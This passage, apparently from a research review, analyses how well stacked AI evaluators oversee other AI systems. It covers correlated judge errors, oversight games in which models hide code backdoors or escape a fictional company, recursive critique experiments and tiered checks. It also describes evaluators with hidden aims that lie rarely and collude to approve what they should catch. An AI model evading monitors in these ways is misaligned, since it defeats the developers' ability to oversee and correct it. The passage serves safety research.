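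Kohli's test probably overstates the problem for clear-cut faults, because it treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the judges in the clinical experiment also seem to have missed some of the same faults. If six judges each caught 84% of faults independently, a majority of at least four would catch about 94%, yet the actual majority caught 87%. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early, and the AI judges passed between 9 and 11 of them.

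Tirole's rewards and Kofman and Lawarree's outside auditors change what supervisors choose to report, so they don't help an evaluator that can't see the fault. Using a judge from another company may not help enough either. In *EngTrace*, removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006, yet judges accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps in nearly all the models' solutions.

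A different kind of check can help much more. In the clinical experiment, the fixed rules alone caught only 71% of faults, but together with the judges' majority vote they caught 97%. That is about what two independent checks would achieve, since the majority vote missed 13% of faults, and 13% of the 29% that the rules missed is just under 4%.

In Datta's argument, supervisors rarely contradict each other because the firm is large. AI evaluators may rarely contradict each other in a stack of any size, because they miss the same things. Another level may then add almost nothing, though this overlap doesn't make it expensive the way wages do in a firm.

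### Copies that the developer can retrain

One could object that the analogy with employees fails from the start, because a firm has to pay people at least what they could earn elsewhere and a model has no job offers. In Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás's model, competition for able managers keeps a firm from gaining by copying its top manager, but a developer can copy an evaluator for the price of running it. Leike and colleagues allow all the agents in their scheme to be copies of one agent.

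A supervisor can also learn more from one check when the agents are copies of one model. If one of 1,000 machinists is idle, the other 999 may still be working hard, but a fault in one of 1,000 copies may exist in all of them. The developer can then retrain the model once and replace every copy. If 5% of the agents' outputs contain a certain fault, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 99.4% chance of including at least one faulty output, whether the agents have produced ten thousand outputs or ten million.

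This undermines the original reason for having layers. Calvo and Wellisz's owner hires supervisors because one person can't watch a large number of workers closely enough. But a developer looking for a common fault that people can recognize needs to check no more outputs from a million copies than from a thousand. Rare faults require much larger samples. A sample of 100 outputs has only about a 1% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10,000, and a developer would need to examine about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

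Developers would still need a stack when people can't judge the work unaided, which is the case recursive reward modelling addresses. How tall the stack must be then depends on how far the final agent's work is beyond what people can judge, and on how much accuracy is lost at each step. The number of agents at the bottom matters much less than the number of production workers does in a firm.

Retraining is less reliable for faults that the evaluators can't detect. DeepSeek's automatic labelling counts a proof as correct when none of its analyses finds a genuine fault. If each of 64 independent analyses had an 80% chance of missing an error, the chance that all of them missed it would be less than one in a million. But if the model can't detect the errors in 5% of flawed proofs, those proofs pass however many analyses it produces. Every copy then learns from them as examples of good work in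 the next round of training.

In the three competitions that DeepSeek used as tests, mathematicians judged that its system fully solved 20 of 24 problems. The system usually identified the real faults in its proofs for the other four, so its blind spots there seem small. Developers can't repeat that test on work that no expert can judge.

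## How much is lost per level in tests of AI oversight

A tall stack is useful only if each level preserves most of the previous level's accuracy. Several experiments measure how well AI systems or people judge one another's work, and a few have three or more levels. None has enough levels to show the best depth directly, so researchers have to calculate it from tests with fewer levels.

### Games between overseers and the systems they oversee

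In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, called the Houdini, from getting away with something.

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to identify which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault that makes a working program fail on one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates what happens.

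Each model receives two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If these are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1/[1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)].

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

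In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, but improved faster as Guards. Houdinis improved faster than Guards only in Backdoor Code. There, more capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they didn't hide faults more skilfully.

Engels and colleagues estimate that when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. All four figures are extrapolations, because the 14 models in the study span only 274 points of general ability. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

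### Why several small steps can beat one large one

These estimates allow for more than one step of oversight. The Guard can first oversee a model only slightly more capable than itself. If that succeeds, the second model counts as trustworthy and becomes the Guard for a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Let D be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let n be the number of equal steps. Let L be the Guard's lead in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability. If both ratings rise one for one with general ability, then, in slightly different notation from the paper's, the chance that every step succeeds is

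[1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400)]^(−n).

Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap per step (D/n) shrinks, but it also gives the Guard more chances to lose. The table shows the result for a total gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Guard wins 50% of games against an equal | Guard wins 91% | Guard wins 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 31.9% | 87.3% |
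| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 88.3% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 23.0% | 85.4% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 9.3% | 77.9% |

A Guard with no lead loses half its games even against an equal, so extra steps only add losses. A Guard with a large lead gains a lot from the first few steps. After that, each step is already so easy that making it easier prevents fewer losses than another step adds. Engels and colleagues prove that as the Guard's lead, D, becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points of lead.

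This model therefore has a best depth, which increases with the gap. Even at that depth, the chance of success falls as the gap widens. In the last column, doubling the gap to 1,600 points lowers the best result from 88% to 78%, because there are more steps and each loses about the same share as before.

The outcome is better if Guards improve faster than Houdinis, as they did in every game except Backdoor Code. The loss at each step can then shrink fast enough to limit the total loss, as in the version of Qian's firm where effort rises with rank. If a Guard wins the first step 85% of the time and gains 100 points on its opponent with each further step, its chances rise to 91%, 95% and 97% over the next three steps, and its chance of winning every step never falls below 68%, however many there are. If its chance stayed at 85% per step, it would have only a 20% chance of winning ten steps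 in a row.

In Backdoor Code, later steps get harder instead. Two steps are best for a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single step is best, though it rarely succeeds.

A high chance of success may still be too low if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If oversight has an 88% chance of succeeding in each generation, the chance that it has never failed drops below one half after six generations.

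Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps. They assume that the steps are independent, but acknowledge that in practice one step could make the errors in another worse or milder.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, ran several levels in sequence to find out whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging that judgement is easier still. A first-level critic reads a question and two answers to it, explains what is right or wrong with the answers, and gives their own answer. A second-level critic also reads two of these critiques and does the same. A third-level critic reads two second-level critiques as well.

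The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees. In some experiments they judged other people's work, and in others the work of two Qwen models, which had already criticized their own answers. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that people answered correctly at each level. Each row covers a different set of questions or a different source of work.

| Whose work people judged | Subject | Answering without help | First-level critique | Second level | Third level |
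|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's | English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Other people's | Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Smaller Qwen model's | English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Larger Qwen model's | English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Smaller Qwen model's | Mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Larger Qwen model's | Mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |

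When people judged people, accuracy rose at every level. Some of that gain could come from the extra work, because a third-level critique draws on six earlier pieces of writing. Wen and colleagues therefore compared these critiques with a majority vote among seven plain answers, which takes about as much effort. The critiques did better than the vote, which reached 85.9% in mathematics and 57.0% in English.

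When people judged AI, the first level helped a lot, but accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four cases. This is weak evidence that two levels is the best depth. If each set had 64 questions, like the sets used when people judged people, the three drops amount to one, two and three questions.

Models gained much less from judging each other. Wen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B mathematics questions that it usually got wrong. Its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique, 35.2% with two and 35.9% with three.

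The model's results on different pairs of inputs show why. When both inputs were right, it answered correctly at least 97% of the time, and when both were wrong, it did so less than 2% of the time. When only one was right, it chose correctly between 52% and 56% of the time, little better than chance.

A critic like this adds almost nothing, however many levels there are. Suppose it accepts two matching answers and picks one at random when they differ. Let x be the share of questions on which both answers are right, and y the share on which only one is. The average accuracy of the two answers and the accuracy of the critic are both x + y/2, whether or not the two answers tend to be wrong on the same questions.

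People must have done better when the answers disagreed. If the two mathematics answers were independent and people never found the right answer when both were wrong, they must have chosen correctly in about 86% of disagreements to reach 82.5%. The models in this experiment were small and are now old, so newer ones may choose better too, but choosing well doesn't help when both answers contain the same mistake.

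### Chains that gain accuracy

Levels can also gain accuracy through training. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small model labels examples for a larger one, which then labels examples for a still larger one. At each step, a separate small network uses the labeling model's internal activity to estimate whether each label is right, and the larger model trains only on the labels that seem most reliable.

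A test of this approach on chess puzzles used a chain of models that grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. With the filter, the last student scored 48.2 when taught through the chain and 44.1 when taught directly by the smallest model. Without the filter, the scores were 39.1 and 38.1. The intermediate teachers therefore didn't reduce accuracy in either case, and they helped more with the filter.

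Some of the gain in such experiments comes from what the student can already do. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model was right 52.6% of the time, and its unfiltered labels raised the largest student's accuracy from 79.4% to 86.0%. The filter also has to learn from questions with known answers and works less well when the kind of task changes, which seriously limits its use for work that no expert can judge.

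Training on other models' judgements can also make evaluators more alike. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers used AI-written reviews to train models to review scientific papers. The models' ratings became more concentrated, and their reviews of the same paper became more similar. Models that had already trained on AI reviews were more susceptible to these effects when they did so again. The experiment had only two rounds, and less varied reviews are not necessarily worse. But if evaluators become more alike with each round, they become less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

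An extra level may improve the explanation for a verdict more than the verdict itself. In the proof checker that Shao and colleagues built, the second level improved the verifier's reasons without making its scores more accurate. This fits the findings of a 2026 survey. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* concludes that stacking AI judges has limited value because they share biases and mostly check judgements for consistency rather than truth.

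### Sending only some cases upwards

The systems above send every case through every level. Others send a case to higher levels only when it seems hard or risky. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested three tiers of AI checkers, modelled on a nurse, a physician and a specialist, on medical safety questions. Removing any tier lowered the scores, and removing the first lowered them most. One likely reason is that a dangerous case never reaches the other tiers if the first settles it wrongly.

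*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for business tasks. Removing the critic, which looks for actions such as unconfirmed or out-of-scope changes, raised one measure of error from 0.5% to 6.3%. Without the verifier, 15.1% of the tasks that agents marked as complete were unfinished. But applying every check to every task raised costs by 139% and lowered the success rate by 3.7%. Over half of tasks needed only light checks, and 14.9% needed the full set.

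The best number of levels in these systems therefore varies from case to case. A developer can keep the average cost low even if a few cases need many levels. That saving depends on whether the lowest level sends the right cases up, so its mistakes limit what the higher levels can do.

### Whether more computation removes the errors

Developers can often reduce errors by running a model several times or letting it reason for longer. How much this helps depends on whether the model makes those errors occasionally or consistently.

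Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but the average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

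Each of the five best models solved every family at least once, so many of their failures look like lapses. Random lapses are easy to remove by majority vote. If a model is wrong 3% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote over three tries is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

But 73% of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than on text and symbols. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests models on scientific images, also found that more work didn't always bring better results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

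Repeating a question doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, and asking another company's model may not help either. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling a plough with taut chains. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 were each asked three times and always answered that the chains hung slack, so a vote among the nine answers would have been unanimous and wrong. Elorian chose its examples, so they don't show how common such cases are.

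The same problem occurs with text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares single AI judges with juries that take the median score of several judges. No jury reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of test cases, even with more powerful models. In 82 of 83 cases where a cheaper kind of judge was confident and wrong, the median score of three more powerful judges was the same wrong answer. The official answer may itself be wrong in some of these cases, but more computation can't reveal that either.

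So for any given set of models, error per level probably can't fall below the rate at which they all repeat the same mistakes. This minimum differs between generations of models. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so better models can be far more reliable. Their figures make simple tasks look harder than they are, because the test included only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed.

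### Five levels

One can roughly estimate the loss in a stack by multiplying the accuracies of its levels. If each of five levels is right 97% of the time, all five are right about 86% of the time (0.97^5). If each is right 86% of the time, roughly the average for consistent answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, all five are right about 47% of the time (0.86^5). These figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real stack, because the models in that test were answering easy questions rather than judging other models' work.

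*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation. Three judges in sequence, each 85% accurate, have a 39% chance of making at least one error. The review recommends using no more than three stages in healthcare unless there is a special justification. It calculated this limit but didn't test it.

Multiplication is correct only if the levels' errors are independent and any single error makes the final verdict wrong. The table shows how much these assumptions matter with five levels.

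| Accuracy of each level | Any error spoils the verdict, independent errors | All levels err on the same cases | One level is enough to catch a fault, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| 86% | 47% | 86% | Over 99.99% |

The first case is closest to recursive reward modelling, where a mistake at the bottom can spread. The last is closest to five separate inspections of the same piece of work. But five inspectors who can each reject work will also reject more good work, and these losses multiply. If each wrongly rejects 3% of good work, only 86% of it survives.

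When levels tend to fail on the same cases, a chain that needs every level to be right becomes more reliable, because fewer cases contain a failure. But repeated inspection becomes less reliable, and if all five levels miss the same errors, together they are about as accurate as one level.

More computation can raise these figures a lot. With three independent tries and a majority vote at each level, the 86% in the top row rises to almost 99%. But suppose each level always gets a fixed 1% of cases wrong, and these cases differ from level to level. Then, however much computing the developer buys, all five levels are right no more than about 95% of the time, and all 20 levels no more than 82%. This kind of stack does have a best depth, because adding a level helps only if the gain from tackling smaller steps exceeds the 1% lost.

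### Evaluators that would gain from a false verdict

None of these experiments includes an evaluator with its own reason to give a wrong verdict. Engels and colleagues instruct the Houdinis in their games to deceive, but the Guards always try to win. The researchers point out that the two sides in a debate could instead work together to mislead the judge.

This omission matters most when there are several steps, because every Guard after the first was the Houdini in the step before. If the second model has a hidden aim and the first Guard fails to notice, the second model becomes the Guard for the third and could approve anything the third does. The formula counts this as a failure at the first step, but the developer would see every step succeed.

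Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal such an evaluator. Suppose one evaluator makes honest mistakes in 3% of cases, and another makes the same mistakes but also lies in one case in 1,000. The second scores only about 0.1 percentage points lower, and few tests are large enough to detect the difference. Yet those lies could fall on the cases that matter most, such as whether a more capable model is safe to release. Running the evaluator again wouldn't help if it told the same lie each time.

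Engels and colleagues suggest training models to behave adversarially instead of just telling them to, but they couldn't do this for many of the models they tested because only the developers can retrain them. A more informative test would run several steps in sequence, train some of the evaluators to prefer one particular false verdict, and measure how often evaluators at later levels noticed.
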